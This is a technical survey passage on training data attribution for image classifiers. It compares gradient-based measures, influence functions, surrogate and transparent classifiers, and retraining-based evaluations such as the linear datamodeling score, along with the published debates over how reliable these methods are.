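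Hanawa and colleagues point out that the product of the error lists can't be negative when two images have the same label, because the entry for that label is negative in both lists and all the others are positive. Gradient measures therefore favour training images with the predicted label, regardless of what those images show. This arithmetic partly explains their success in tests that check whether the top-ranked image has the predicted label.

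Full gradients also cover the earlier layers, but comparing them takes much more time or memory. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) used a ResNet-18, a mid-sized convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Comparing one test image's full gradient with those of the training images took more than an hour and a half. Random compression cut this to 0.016 seconds after 18 minutes of preparation, but required about 5,480 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 21 megabytes for methods that stored embeddings.

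### Direction or size

Suppose a network has only two parameters and the query's gradient is (1, 0). Training image A has gradient (0.9, 0.1), and training image B has gradient (3, 6). The dot product with the query's gradient is larger for B (3) than for A (0.9). The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so it compares only their directions. It is larger for A (0.99) than for B (0.45).

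The dot product is the better measure of how much an image can change the prediction. A small training step on B would lower the query's loss more than three times as much as a step on A with the same learning rate. But B's gradient points mainly along the second parameter, which doesn't affect the query's loss, so most of the change from training on B affects other images. A's gradient points in almost exactly the same direction as the query's.

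Normalisation can also give a high rank to images that have little effect on the model. An image with gradient (0.001, 0) can have a cosine of 1, although a training step on it would hardly change anything. Images the network already fits well have tiny gradients like this, and they can make up most of a list ranked by cosine. A viewer may find the list convincing, but a developer who deletes those images and retrains should not expect the prediction to change.

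Of the two gradients' lengths, only the training image's affects the ranking, since the query's is the same in every comparison. Embeddings have the same problem, because an image with a long embedding can have a large dot product with almost any query. Straight-line distance, the usual measure for nearest neighbours, avoids this problem. If the three gradients above were embeddings, A would be 0.14 from the query and B would be 6.3 away.

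### Why unusual images top so many lists

In a network with two labels, the length of an image's error list is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the image's own label. This factor is 0.01 for an image with p = 0.99, and 0.99 for an image the network gets badly wrong, with p = 0.01. If their embeddings are equally long, the second image's last-layer gradient is 99 times as long as the first's. The second image then has a larger dot product with the query whenever its cosine with the query exceeds about 0.01, even if the first image's gradient points in exactly the query's direction.

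Hanawa and colleagues found that, in a convolutional network trained on part of CIFAR-10, influence functions and the gradient dot product selected only images with very long gradients as the most relevant, though few training images had such gradients. The same images kept appearing for different queries, regardless of class. The cosine of gradients did not select them. Influence functions do no better than the dot product because the inverse Hessian does not cancel the gradient's length. It also magnifies the part of the gradient that lies in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and unusual images often have most of their effect in those directions.

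The images that still have a high loss after training are mostly mislabelled, ambiguous or rare. Their high scores may be correct. A horse labelled "deer" may raise the probability of "deer" for hundreds of queries, and the developer would want to know that. But the same image would appear in the answer for every other deer, so someone who asks why the network called this particular antelope a deer learns little from it.

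In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) distinguish an image's local influence, on one prediction, from its global influence, on the model as a whole. An influence function compares the effects of changing each training image's weight by the same small amount. RelatIF, short for relative influence, instead changes each image's weight until the change in the model reaches a fixed limit, then finds the image that changes the query's loss most.

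One version limits how far the parameters move. Changing the weight of image i by ε moves them by about εH⁻¹gᵢ, leaving out the factor 1/n that all images share. An image that moves them a long way reaches the limit at a small ε, so its influence has to be divided by the length of that movement:

relative influence of i = gₓᵀH⁻¹gᵢ / ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖

Geometrically, the ordinary influence is the part of the movement along the query's gradient, multiplied by the length of that gradient. The relative influence is the cosine of the angle between the movement and the gradient, multiplied by the gradient's length, which is the same for every training image. This cosine takes the curvature into account.

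The other version limits the average squared change in the loss across the data. It divides by √(gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ), the square root of the training image's estimated self-influence, which is the image's effect on the model's loss on that same image. This version counts parameter changes only to the extent that they change predictions.

In the two-parameter example, suppose the curvature is 1 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. Ordinary influence still ranks B above A, with scores of 3 and 0.9. With a limit on the parameters, A scores 0.91 and B only 0.12, because B moves the parameters 24 units in the flat second direction. With a limit on the losses, A scores 0.98 and B 0.24. B scores higher than it did with the parameter limit because moving along a flat direction changes the losses less than the distance suggests.

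RelatIF finds training images that are specific to the query, but these images often have a smaller total effect on the prediction. If the influence estimates are right, removing the top image on the ordinary list changes the prediction at least as much as removing the top image on the relative list, and usually more. The ordinary list is therefore a better starting point for a developer who wants to fix an error. The relative list is better for showing someone which training images are specifically related to the query.

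### Replacing the last layer with a transparent classifier

All these measures are applied after the network has made its prediction, so the selection of images doesn't affect the prediction. Some researchers instead build classifiers that make their predictions using the examples shown as the explanation.

In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a neural network as usual, then replace its last layer with one of three simple classifiers fitted to the embeddings. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the most common label among the k training examples closest to the query. A decision tree sorts the embeddings by a series of yes-or-no conditions and bases its prediction on the training examples that meet the same conditions as the query. The third classifier groups the training examples into clusters and predicts from the cluster that the query falls into. In each case the researchers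 can list exactly which training examples determined the label.

Su and colleagues note that the list is faithful to the new classifier, not the original network, and that the two can give different predictions. They tested the method only on text, using seven language models on two tasks, detecting toxic speech and judging how one sentence bears on the truth of another. They describe the new classifiers' accuracy as largely comparable to that of the original models. Between 12% and 27% of the differences they measured were statistically significant, and some of these favored the new classifier. The method needs only embeddings, so it should work for images too, but these results don't show how much accuracy an image classifier would lose.

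Even a fully transparent classifier can be hard to explain briefly. Suppose it predicts the majority label among the five training images most similar to the input, and the nearest two are antelopes while the other three are deer. It predicts "deer", but a viewer who sees only the nearest two would expect "antelope". Showing all five solves the problem here, but not when a prediction depends on hundreds of examples, as it can with a decision tree or a cluster. Using fewer examples to make the prediction keeps the explanation short and complete, but may make the classifier less accurate.

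The explanation also covers only the last step, the vote among neighbours. The network learned its embeddings from the whole training set, including images that never appear among the neighbours. If a developer deletes one of the three deer images from the stored examples, anyone can work out the new vote. But retraining the network without that image may shift all the embeddings in ways that can't be predicted from the old vote.

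The vote can still be useful to someone contesting a decision. Su and colleagues looked for sets of training examples whose removal would reverse a prediction, and found them more often and more reliably than an earlier method did. Such a set is a sound basis for a challenge if the organisation makes its decisions with the transparent classifier, but not if it uses the original network, which is a different system.

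### DualXDA and its surrogate

Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues also refit the last layer on fixed embeddings, but they do so to explain the existing network. Their new layer is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the original. It is a support-vector machine, which separates the labels with the widest possible margin between the boundary and the nearest training images. They first called the method DualView, and it later became part of DualXDA, which Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*.

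Fitting the surrogate gives each training image a weight for each label. An image's attribution score for a label is this weight multiplied by the dot product of the image's embedding and the query's. The scores for a label add up exactly to the surrogate's output for that label. Images with the label get positive weights and other images get negative ones, except that images safely beyond the margin get a weight of zero. The list of images with nonzero scores is therefore short, and its length depends on a setting that allows more or fewer images inside the margin.

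A simplified example with one number per embedding shows what the scores mean. Two training deer have the embeddings 1 and 3, and one antelope has −2. The surrogate multiplies an embedding by a number w and predicts "deer" if the result is positive. The result must be at least 1 for each deer and at most −1 for the antelope. The smallest w that meets these conditions is 1, and it gives the widest margin. Only the deer at 1 prevents w from being smaller, so that deer gets all the weight.

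For a query at 2.9, the surrogate's output is 2.9. The method credits all of it to the deer at 1 and none to the deer at 3, although the deer at 3 is far closer to the query. The zero is correct for the surrogate, since deleting the deer at 3 leaves w at 1. But deleting the deer at 1 lowers w only to 0.5, because the constraint from the antelope prevents a lower value. The output then drops to 1.45, a change half as large as the deer's score of 2.9. So the scores show how much each training image contributes to the surrogate's output, but they don't measure the effect of deleting an image, even on the surrogate.

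Whether the scores also apply to the original network depends on how closely the surrogate matches it. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues rely on theoretical work showing that, under certain conditions, gradient descent leads a network towards the same widest-margin solution as a support-vector machine. One condition is that the network can separate all the training labels. They also cite experiments that found a similar tendency in networks the theory doesn't cover. These findings are a good reason to try a support-vector machine rather than another surrogate, but a network that stopped training early may be far from the widest-margin solution. Like the wrapper boxes, the surrogate takes the embeddings as given, so its scores cannot show which images shaped the earlier layers.

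For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, DualView took 42 seconds to prepare and then 0.003 seconds per query, while influence functions took 785 seconds per query even when restricted to the last layer. DualView was therefore about 260,000 times as fast per query, but only about 19 times as fast for a single query when preparation is included. On a small network for handwritten digits, it was about a million times as fast per query. Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues report that DualXDA is up to 4,100,000 times as fast as the original influence functions and up to 11,000 times as fast as the fastest approximation of them.

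Most of this speed comes from using stored embeddings, not the support-vector machine. The method of Yeh and colleagues, which also multiplies embedding similarities by weights, took 0.0032 seconds per query in the same comparison.

DualXDA can also show which parts of a training image mattered. Each score is a sum over the entries of the embedding, and a feature attribution technique called layer-wise relevance propagation can trace each entry's share back through the earlier layers to the pixels. This produces two heatmaps, one on the query and one on the training image. For a handwritten 9 that the classifier misclassified as a 3, the heatmaps linked the horizontal strokes of several training 3s to parts of the slanted 9, a link that viewers would have had to guess from the images alone.

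### Networks that learn to name a training image

*Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025) describes classifiers that are trained to link each prediction to training images. The simplest design has one output for each training image instead of one for each label, and the network learns to match each training image to its own output. Given a new image, the classifier finds the output with the highest value and predicts the label of the corresponding training image.

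A network that learns only to recognise individual images classifies new ones poorly. Kayyam and colleagues therefore sometimes replace the correct image's number during training with that of a random image from the same class. They also test networks with two heads, which are separate sets of final layers that share the same early layers. One head predicts the label and the other selects a training image, either from the whole training set or only from the predicted class.

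| Design | Does the cited image determine the label? | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head, always the image's own number | Yes | 84.6% | 30.3% |
| One head, a classmate's number half the time | Yes | 98.8% | 65.1% |
| Two heads, choosing from all images | No | 99.4% | 75.7% |
| Two heads, choosing within the predicted class | No | 99.1% | 83.2% |

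In the one-head designs, the citation is faithful in a narrow sense, since the classifier reads the label directly from the cited image. But replacing the numbers half the time weakens the connection between an output and its image, because much of what the network learns about output number 500 then comes from other images of the same class. Replacement more than doubles the accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it also makes it less clear why the network cites image 500 rather than another image of the same class. If the network were retrained without the cited image, it might also produce the same label and cite a similar image instead.

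In the two-head designs, the cited image plays no part in the decision. When the second head chooses within the predicted class, it can do so only after the decision is made. Kayyam and colleagues trained the second head to recognise training images, so for a new picture it retrieves one that is similar by a learned measure. They describe this as the training image most likely to have contributed to the prediction, but they did not train the second head to measure contributions.

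One of their own experiments shows how often the two heads can disagree. They trained a two-head network on 30% of the handwritten digits. The first head labelled 98.9% of test digits correctly, but the top image from the second head belonged to the right class for only 79.7%. So for at least 19% of the test digits, the network predicted one digit and the top image showed another. They must have measured this without restricting the second head to images of the predicted class, since with that restriction the heads would always agree. The restriction would hide such disagreements from a viewer, but it would not make the top image a cause of the prediction.

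The best accuracy on CIFAR-10, 83.2%, is also low for a dataset on which ordinary convolutional networks often exceed 90%. Kayyam and colleagues did little to optimise accuracy, so the design may not account for the whole gap. The network's size is a more basic obstacle. For 60,000 handwritten digits, the last layer of the one-head network contains about 123 million of the network's 129 million parameters, and the number grows with every training image. For ImageNet, the same kind of layer would need about 2.6 billion parameters. Kayyam and colleagues suggest giving numbers only to a representative selection of images, which keeps the layer small, but the network can then never return the others.

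## Testing attributions by retraining

Influence estimates, gradient products and surrogates all score training images. The direct way to check these scores is to change the training data, retrain the model and see how its prediction for the query image changes. Researchers do this in several ways, which differ mainly in how many images they remove at a time.

### Removing one image, or the top of the list

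The oldest test compares estimates with leave-one-out effects. A researcher picks a query image and perhaps 50 training images, trains a network without each of them in turn, and correlates the 50 measured effects with the 50 estimates. The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line. The Spearman correlation compares only how the effects and the estimates rank the training images, which is enough if the estimates are used to choose which images to show.

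Few researchers can run this test on many queries. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) point out in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that Koh and Liang reported this correlation for a single test image, and that a later paper used ten. Researchers also tend to test the training images with the highest estimated scores, so a good result is little evidence that the rest of the ranking is accurate.

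Another test retrains the network without the k highest-scoring images and measures how much the query's loss rises. This is closer to what a viewer wants to know about a gallery of supporting images. The rise has to be compared with the rise from removing k random images of the same class, because training on fewer deer images usually makes a network slightly less likely to predict "deer", whichever ones are removed. The test also has to remove many more images than a viewer sees, because removing three images out of 50,000 rarely changes the loss by more than it varies between training runs.

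Researchers can also increase k until the predicted label changes, and record how many images that took. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas and colleagues ran a version of this test on 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, changing labels instead of deleting images. For each test image, they found the wrong class with the highest average score across about 10,000 networks trained on all the data. They gave that label to the k training images with the largest datamodel weights, for values of k from 2 to 256, and trained 20 networks on each altered training set. They estimated the k at which the average margin, the score of the right label minus the highest score of any other, fell to zero.

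Testing each value of k took 6,000 training runs, 20 for each of the 300 test images. Even the largest altered set was only about 0.5% of the 50,000 training images. Ilyas and colleagues found that far fewer images had to be mislabelled than deleted to flip a prediction. This makes sense because deleting an image of a deer only removes its support for "deer", while relabelling it also adds support for another answer.

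The count is an upper limit on the size of the smallest set of images that would flip the prediction, since a better choice of images might flip it sooner. This makes the count a fair way to compare attribution methods on the same query, because the method whose list flips the prediction after fewer changes was better at finding the images that supported it. Counts for different queries are harder to compare, because one of the predictions may have been close to flipping from the start.

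### The linear datamodeling score

All these tests concentrate on a few training images. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023), uses every score at once. Researchers draw m random subsets of the training images, all of the same size and often half of the full set. They train networks on each subset and record the average output for the query, such as the margin. To get the prediction for a subset, they add up the attribution scores of the images in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists:

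LDS = rank correlation, over subsets S₁ to Sₘ, of (sum of the scores in Sⱼ) and (average output after training on Sⱼ)

When there are no ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose a method scores four training images, a, b, c and d, as 3, 1, 0 and −2, and someone trains networks on four pairs of these images.

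| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured output | Measured rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 1 |
| a, c | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 | 1 |
| b, d | −1 | 3 | 0.3 | 4 | 1 |
| c, d | −2 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the LDS is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. The scores correctly predict that the two pairs containing a have higher outputs than the two containing d, but they put b and c in the wrong order. Replacing b with c raised the output in both comparisons, from 2.1 to 2.4 and from 0.3 to 0.5, although b has the higher score. Swapping those two scores would raise the LDS to 1. Four subsets are far too few for a real test, since a random order would reach 0.6 or more about 21% of the time. Wang and colleagues used 100 subsets to test ASTRA and averaged the LDS over 100 query images.

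A method could have a perfect LDS and still put images on the wrong side of a gallery that separates supporting from opposing images. Subtracting 4 from every score in the example gives −1, −3, −4 and −6. Each pair's sum falls by 8, so the order of the sums stays the same and the LDS is still 0.6, but the scores now mark all four images as opposing the prediction. Because the subsets all have the same size, the LDS doesn't depend on where zero lies.

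The LDS can also be high when the most important image is missing from the top of the list. Suppose one training image has an effect of 10, 5,000 others have effects of +1, and another 5,000 have effects of −1. Suppose also that effects add up exactly and training has no noise. An image's contribution to the variation between random halves is proportional to the square of its effect, so the large one accounts for 100/10,100, or about 1%. A method that scores it 0 and gets all the others right has an LDS above 0.99. A method that gets only the large one right and scores the others 0 has an LDS of about 0.1, but it would be more useful to someone who sees only the top image.

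Averaging also hides differences between queries, since a mean of 0.6 can come from scores near 0.9 for some queries and 0.3 for others. In TRAK's experiments on two CIFAR-10 classes, queries with a high LDS on random halves of the training set also tended to have a high LDS on subsets of 75%, so comparisons between queries don't depend heavily on which of these sizes is used. But both sizes remove a quarter or more of the data, while a developer may plan to delete only twenty images.

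### When two training runs disagree

All these tests treat the result of retraining as the truth, but that result varies with the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the model's starting values and the order of the training images. With one seed, removing a photograph of a deer might raise the query's loss from 0.36 to 0.51, an effect of +0.15. With another, it might lower the loss from 0.45 to 0.40, an effect of −0.05. The same image would then seem to support the prediction under the first seed and oppose it under the second.

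Nguyen, Seo and Oh measured how often this noise hides the effect. They kept the training sets small so that they could test every pair of a training and a test image. They used 150 training and 900 test images of three handwritten digits (135,000 pairs), and 500 of each from CIFAR-10 (250,000 pairs). They trained a small convolutional network ten times with and without each training image, about 5,000 runs for CIFAR-10, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. For each pair, they used a t-test to check whether the average effect was distinguishable from zero. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

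| What varied between runs | Average p-value, digits | Average p-value, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Order of the images only | 0.025 | 0.487 |

Images with no effect would give an average of about 0.5, so for a typical CIFAR-10 pair the leave-one-out effect was undetectable even after ten runs on each side. Fixing the starting values helped a great deal on the digits but much less on CIFAR-10. Larger networks were noisier. When only the order varied, adding a third layer raised the average for the digits from 0.025 to 0.370. The average reached 0.786 for a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate, although the transformer had slightly fewer trainable parameters than the three-layer network.

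These training sets were tiny, and one image out of 500 should matter more than one out of 50,000, so noise is probably at least as big a problem with training sets of ordinary size. Nguyen, Seo and Oh found some pairs with a stable effect in most of their experiments, but such pairs were rare, and they advise trusting attributions only for those pairs. Finding them requires the repeated training that attribution methods are supposed to avoid.

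The estimates also varied with the seed. Influence functions had average p-values of 0.352 on the digits and 0.575 on CIFAR-10, close to those of the real effects. The cosine of gradients was far steadier, with an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, but this is no advantage when the effect itself varies, and Nguyen, Seo and Oh call the method overconfident. None of the methods' average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effects on the digits when the starting values varied.

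*f-INE* (2025) shows that a training example's influence score can depend on the order of the data. One example scored high when it was the first of its class to appear early in training, and much lower when it appeared later. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when the researchers reshuffled the data. If an image happened to come first, a high score may correctly describe its influence in that run but be a poor prediction of its influence in the next.

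The usual remedy is to average over seeds, both for the scores and for the retrained networks. Smaller effects require more seeds. If the loss on the query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Measuring an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 then takes 200 runs with the image and 200 without it. Removing half the data usually changes the output much more than removing one image does, which is a large part of why researchers have moved to the LDS.

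Training noise still lowers the LDS. If subsets and seeds contribute equally to the variation in a single network's output, even perfect scores would reach a correlation of only about 0.71 with one network per subset, 0.91 with five, and 0.99 with fifty. *TRAK* reports lower values with one network per subset than with five for this reason. An equally good method may therefore have a lower LDS in a paper that used fewer networks per subset.

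Averaging also changes what the score means. The average describes what the training procedure usually does, but a person who has received a prediction from one network wants to know about that network. An average can also miss an effect. For example, every network trained with a certain image might give "deer" a probability of 0.70, while half of those trained without it give 0.95 and the other half 0.45. The mean is 0.70 in both cases, but how far anyone can rely on a single network depends on whether the image was in the training set. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore propose predicting how the whole distribution of outputs depends on the data, and they report training examples that changed the distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean.

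### The dispute over influence functions

Koh and Liang got a good result for a network with about 2,600 parameters, which left open whether influence functions would work for larger ones. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested this in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* and reached a pessimistic conclusion.

They began with a small dataset of flower measurements, for which they could calculate the exact Hessian, so errors in approximating it could not explain a bad result. For a network with one hidden layer, the rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Weight decay adds the same curvature in every direction, so fewer directions are nearly flat. The correlation also dropped as they made the network deeper, and it fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened it from 8 units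 to 50.

For image classifiers they took two test images per network, the one with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 training images that had the highest estimated influence. These are the rank correlations for most of the networks they trained with weight decay, from the smallest to the deepest:

| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
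|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The correlations decline fairly clearly with depth, but each one is imprecise because it comes from one test image and 40 training images. With 40 unrelated pairs, a correlation varies around zero by about 0.16 by chance. The advice about weight decay is also weakly supported on CIFAR-10. For the test image with the highest loss, three of the five networks had higher correlations without weight decay, and ResNet-18's rose from 0.42 with it to 0.69 without it.

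Agreement also depended on which images were chosen. Among high-loss test images for the small network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92. Agreement fell sharply when Basu and colleagues replaced the most influential training images with ones near the 30th percentile of the scores. One would expect this drop if the measured effects are noisy, because noise makes the order of images with nearly equal effects almost random.

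Their ImageNet experiment shows a problem with the retraining. They trained a ResNet-50, chose two test images, and removed each of 50 influential training images in turn. After each removal, they continued training from the existing parameters for two more passes through the data, about 5% of the original training, instead of starting again. The correlations were below 0.15. When they continued for two passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The network had not finished learning, and these changes in loss could easily hide the effect of removing one image among 1.2 million.

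Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that influence functions, as people actually compute them for neural networks, estimate something other than the result of retraining. They named it the proximal Bregman response function. Start from the finished network and look for new parameters that minimise

(average difference between new and old predictions) − (1/n)(loss on image i) + (λ/2)(squared distance from the old parameters)

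The middle term rewards a higher loss on image i, which corresponds to forgetting that image. The other two keep the network's parameters, and its predictions on the training images, close to what they were. "Bregman" refers to the measure of difference between predictions, which is derived from the loss function. With a linear approximation of the network and quadratic approximations of the differences, the solution is exactly the influence estimate with the Gauss–Newton matrix and damping λ. The derivation doesn't require the network to have reached a minimum.

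The model with the labels 2, 4 and 9 shows how the two targets differ. Suppose training stopped when the model predicted 6, before it reached the mean of 5. Removing the 9 and training to the end gives 3, a shift of −3. One unit of that shift comes from the extra training, which would take the model from 6 to 5 even with all three labels. With squared error and no damping, the proximal Bregman response moves the prediction to 4.5 when the 9 is removed and leaves it at 6 when nothing is removed. The response therefore excludes the drift that spoiled the ImageNet experiment, but its shift of −1.5 is also smaller than the −2 between two fully trained models.

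Hong and colleagues list four sources of disagreement, besides unfinished training, that Bae, Ng and colleagues distinguished: where retraining starts, the damping, the linear approximation, and errors in solving for the inverse Hessian. Basu and colleagues had considered the starting point a minor matter because retraining from scratch and retraining from the existing parameters gave similar correlations.

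The reply explains why influence functions can be a consistent calculation and still predict retraining badly. It is less useful to a developer who wants to delete an image, because the developer will get the retrained network, not the proximal response. Some researchers nevertheless evaluate their estimates against the proximal response. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), a study of removing groups of images, does this instead of comparing its estimates with retraining. Such a test can show that a calculation is accurate, but not whether it would help someone decide what to delete.

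In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) used the procedures from earlier papers to check influence functions under conditions where the convexity assumption holds. They then examined those procedures and their metrics, and concluded that the way researchers validate influence functions may cause the fragility they observe. According to Hong and colleagues, Epifano and colleagues also claim that regularisation such as weight decay is not enough to solve the problem, which fits the mixed CIFAR-10 results.

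By 2025, Mlodozeniec and colleagues had justified influence functions in another way. Using a distributional framework, they derived the formula as the limit of unrolled differentiation, without the restrictive assumption of convexity. Under this framework, influence functions describe many possible training runs, so a poor match with any single pair of runs is unsurprising.

ASTRA's later success is compatible with the results of Basu and colleagues, because influence functions can be moderately good at one task and bad at another. ASTRA's LDS of 0.6 was measured by removing random halves of a small training set and averaging over 50 networks, while Basu and colleagues' correlations were measured by removing one image and training once. Their pessimistic result is still more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a particular photograph caused a mistake.

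### Settings that change the score

An attribution method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied the settings of influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and a related method, LoGra. The experiments used a simple network for handwritten digits, a ResNet-9 for two CIFAR-10 classes, and a language model, and measured each LDS with 50 retrained networks.

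Raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one version of influence functions. The best setting for one network could be a bad one for another. For example, computing the scores from a checkpoint after five passes through the data worked best for the digit classifier but poorly for the ResNet-9. More training before computing the scores sometimes lowered the LDS, and Wang, Deng and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

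They explain that TRAK often gets worse with longer compressed gradients because its usual settings include no damping. Once they tuned the damping, longer gradients gave a better LDS. TRAK may therefore perform better than comparisons using its default settings suggest.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) reaches a compatible result through theory. Replacing the network with a linear model makes the scores substantially less accurate, but TRAK can still separate highly influential training examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy that separation. The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they are at best a guide for most image classifiers.

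Tuning these settings in the usual way would require retraining hundreds or thousands of times, and anyone able to do that has little need for the estimates. Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a way to choose the damping using only one trained network. From that network they compute an indicator between 0 and 1, which approaches 1 when the damping is so much larger than the curvature that the method treats all directions alike. They choose the damping at which the indicator averages 0.5 over a set of test images. In six experiments, five of them on images, this generally gave a good LDS, and in many cases one close to the best available. The theory behind the indicator gives only a sufficient condition for more damping to help, and the value 0.5 is a rule of thumb, though 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

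### The best scores on image classifiers

Most of the higher scores come from small training sets. Li, Le and colleagues (2025) worked at a larger scale in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, with 50,000 ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Their method multiplies each layer's contribution to the scores by a weight. It learns the weights by increasing the average score of the top-ranked training images relative to the overall size of the scores. Learning the weights takes under a minute and needs no retraining.

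| Network | Method | LDS, ordinary | LDS, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TracIn | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Vision transformer | TracIn | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Vision transformer | TRAK | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The weights are learned from the method's own top-ranked images, so they could in principle reinforce its mistakes. The LDS is an independent check, and it improved in all four cases but remains low. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it accounts for, so an LDS of 0.24 accounts for about 6%, and the 0.6 that ASTRA reached on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images accounts for 36%. Part of the gap may come from the number of networks trained on each subset. Li and colleagues did not test ASTRA on ImageNet.

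In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom report a much higher LDS, near 1.0, for removing a random 1% of the training data, while the other methods they tested often stayed below 0.4. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that a single pass of MAGIC's calculation for a query predicts the effect of removing any subset. MAGIC's test is easier than the usual one because the random choices are fixed, so seed noise does not obscure the target, and because removing 1% of the data changes the network far less than removing half. When 20% was removed, MAGIC's LDS was already lower, as expected from a straight-line approximation. Still, deleting a small number of images is the change a developer is most likely to make. If the developer controls the training run and has enough compute to run the calculation for each query, MAGIC predicts the effect on that run better than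 any other method tested so far.

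## Why convincing examples can be unfaithful

Few researchers have the computing power to retrain hundreds of networks to check an attribution method, so many instead look at the training images it returns and ask whether these make sense as reasons for the prediction. Hanawa and colleagues turned this inspection into two tests of plausibility and added a simple test of faithfulness. They regard all three as minimum requirements for explaining predictions with similar examples, so a method that passes them may still be poor.

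### Three minimum requirements

The *model randomization test* checks whether a ranking of training images depends on the trained network. Researchers rank the images for a query twice, once with the trained network and once with an untrained network that has the same design but random parameters. The rank correlation between the two rankings should be close to 0 because the two networks process the query differently. Pixel distance fails the test because it gives the same ranking both times, so the correlation is 1.

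The *identical class test* requires the top-ranked training image to have the label that the network predicted for the query. A method's score is the share of queries that pass the test.

The *identical subclass test* is stricter. Researchers randomly sort the original classes into two groups and train a network to tell only the groups apart. When the network puts a query image in the right group, the top-ranked training image should come from the query's original class. If cats and frogs are in the same group, the top image for a cat should be another cat. Hanawa and colleagues concede that some viewers would accept a frog as a reason for calling a cat an animal, but they want explanations that also convince the viewers who would not. They sort the classes at random so that no method benefits from matching a natural grouping, such as animals and vehicles.

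They applied the tests to fourteen measures on six datasets, two each of images, text and tables. They repeated each test ten times with 500 test examples. The averages below cover all six datasets, and the last two columns give the results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 alone.

| Measure | Randomization test | Class, average | Subclass, average | Class, CIFAR-10 | Subclass, CIFAR-10 |
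|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs (pixels, for images) | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% | 26% | 29% |
| Cosine of embeddings | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% | 78% | 33% |
| Cosine across all hidden layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% | 71% | 50% |
| Influence functions | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% | 10% | 6% |
| RelatIF | Passed | 77.9% | 65.9% | 12% | 15% |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 70.1% | 40.3% | 71% | 24% |
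| Gradient cosine | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% | 99% | 43% |

Pixel distance does not use the network, yet on average it finds an example of the right class for 61.5% of queries. Influence functions depend on the network but find one for only 37.2%, and on CIFAR-10 they do no better than a random choice among ten classes. Gradient cosine passes the randomization test and has the highest average on the other two tests. Hanawa and colleagues recommend it as the only measure that did well on all three.

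Most of the measures do worse on photographs than their averages suggest. Pixel distance finds the right class for 93% of handwritten digits but only about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images. Gradient cosine drops to 43% on the CIFAR-10 subclass test. Picking a random image from the right group would succeed about 20% of the time if each group held five classes. People also usually see more than one training image. When Hanawa and colleagues required all ten of the highest-ranked images to come from the query's original class, gradient cosine succeeded for about 1% of queries with this network.

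A measure may fail the subclass test because of how the network represents images, rather than because of a flaw in the measure. The test assumes that a network trained only to group cats and frogs together still represents them differently. Hanawa and colleagues plotted the internal representations and found only vague clusters for CIFAR-10. If the network represents a certain cat and a certain frog alike, the frog could be a faithful explanation of the cat's classification and still fail the test.

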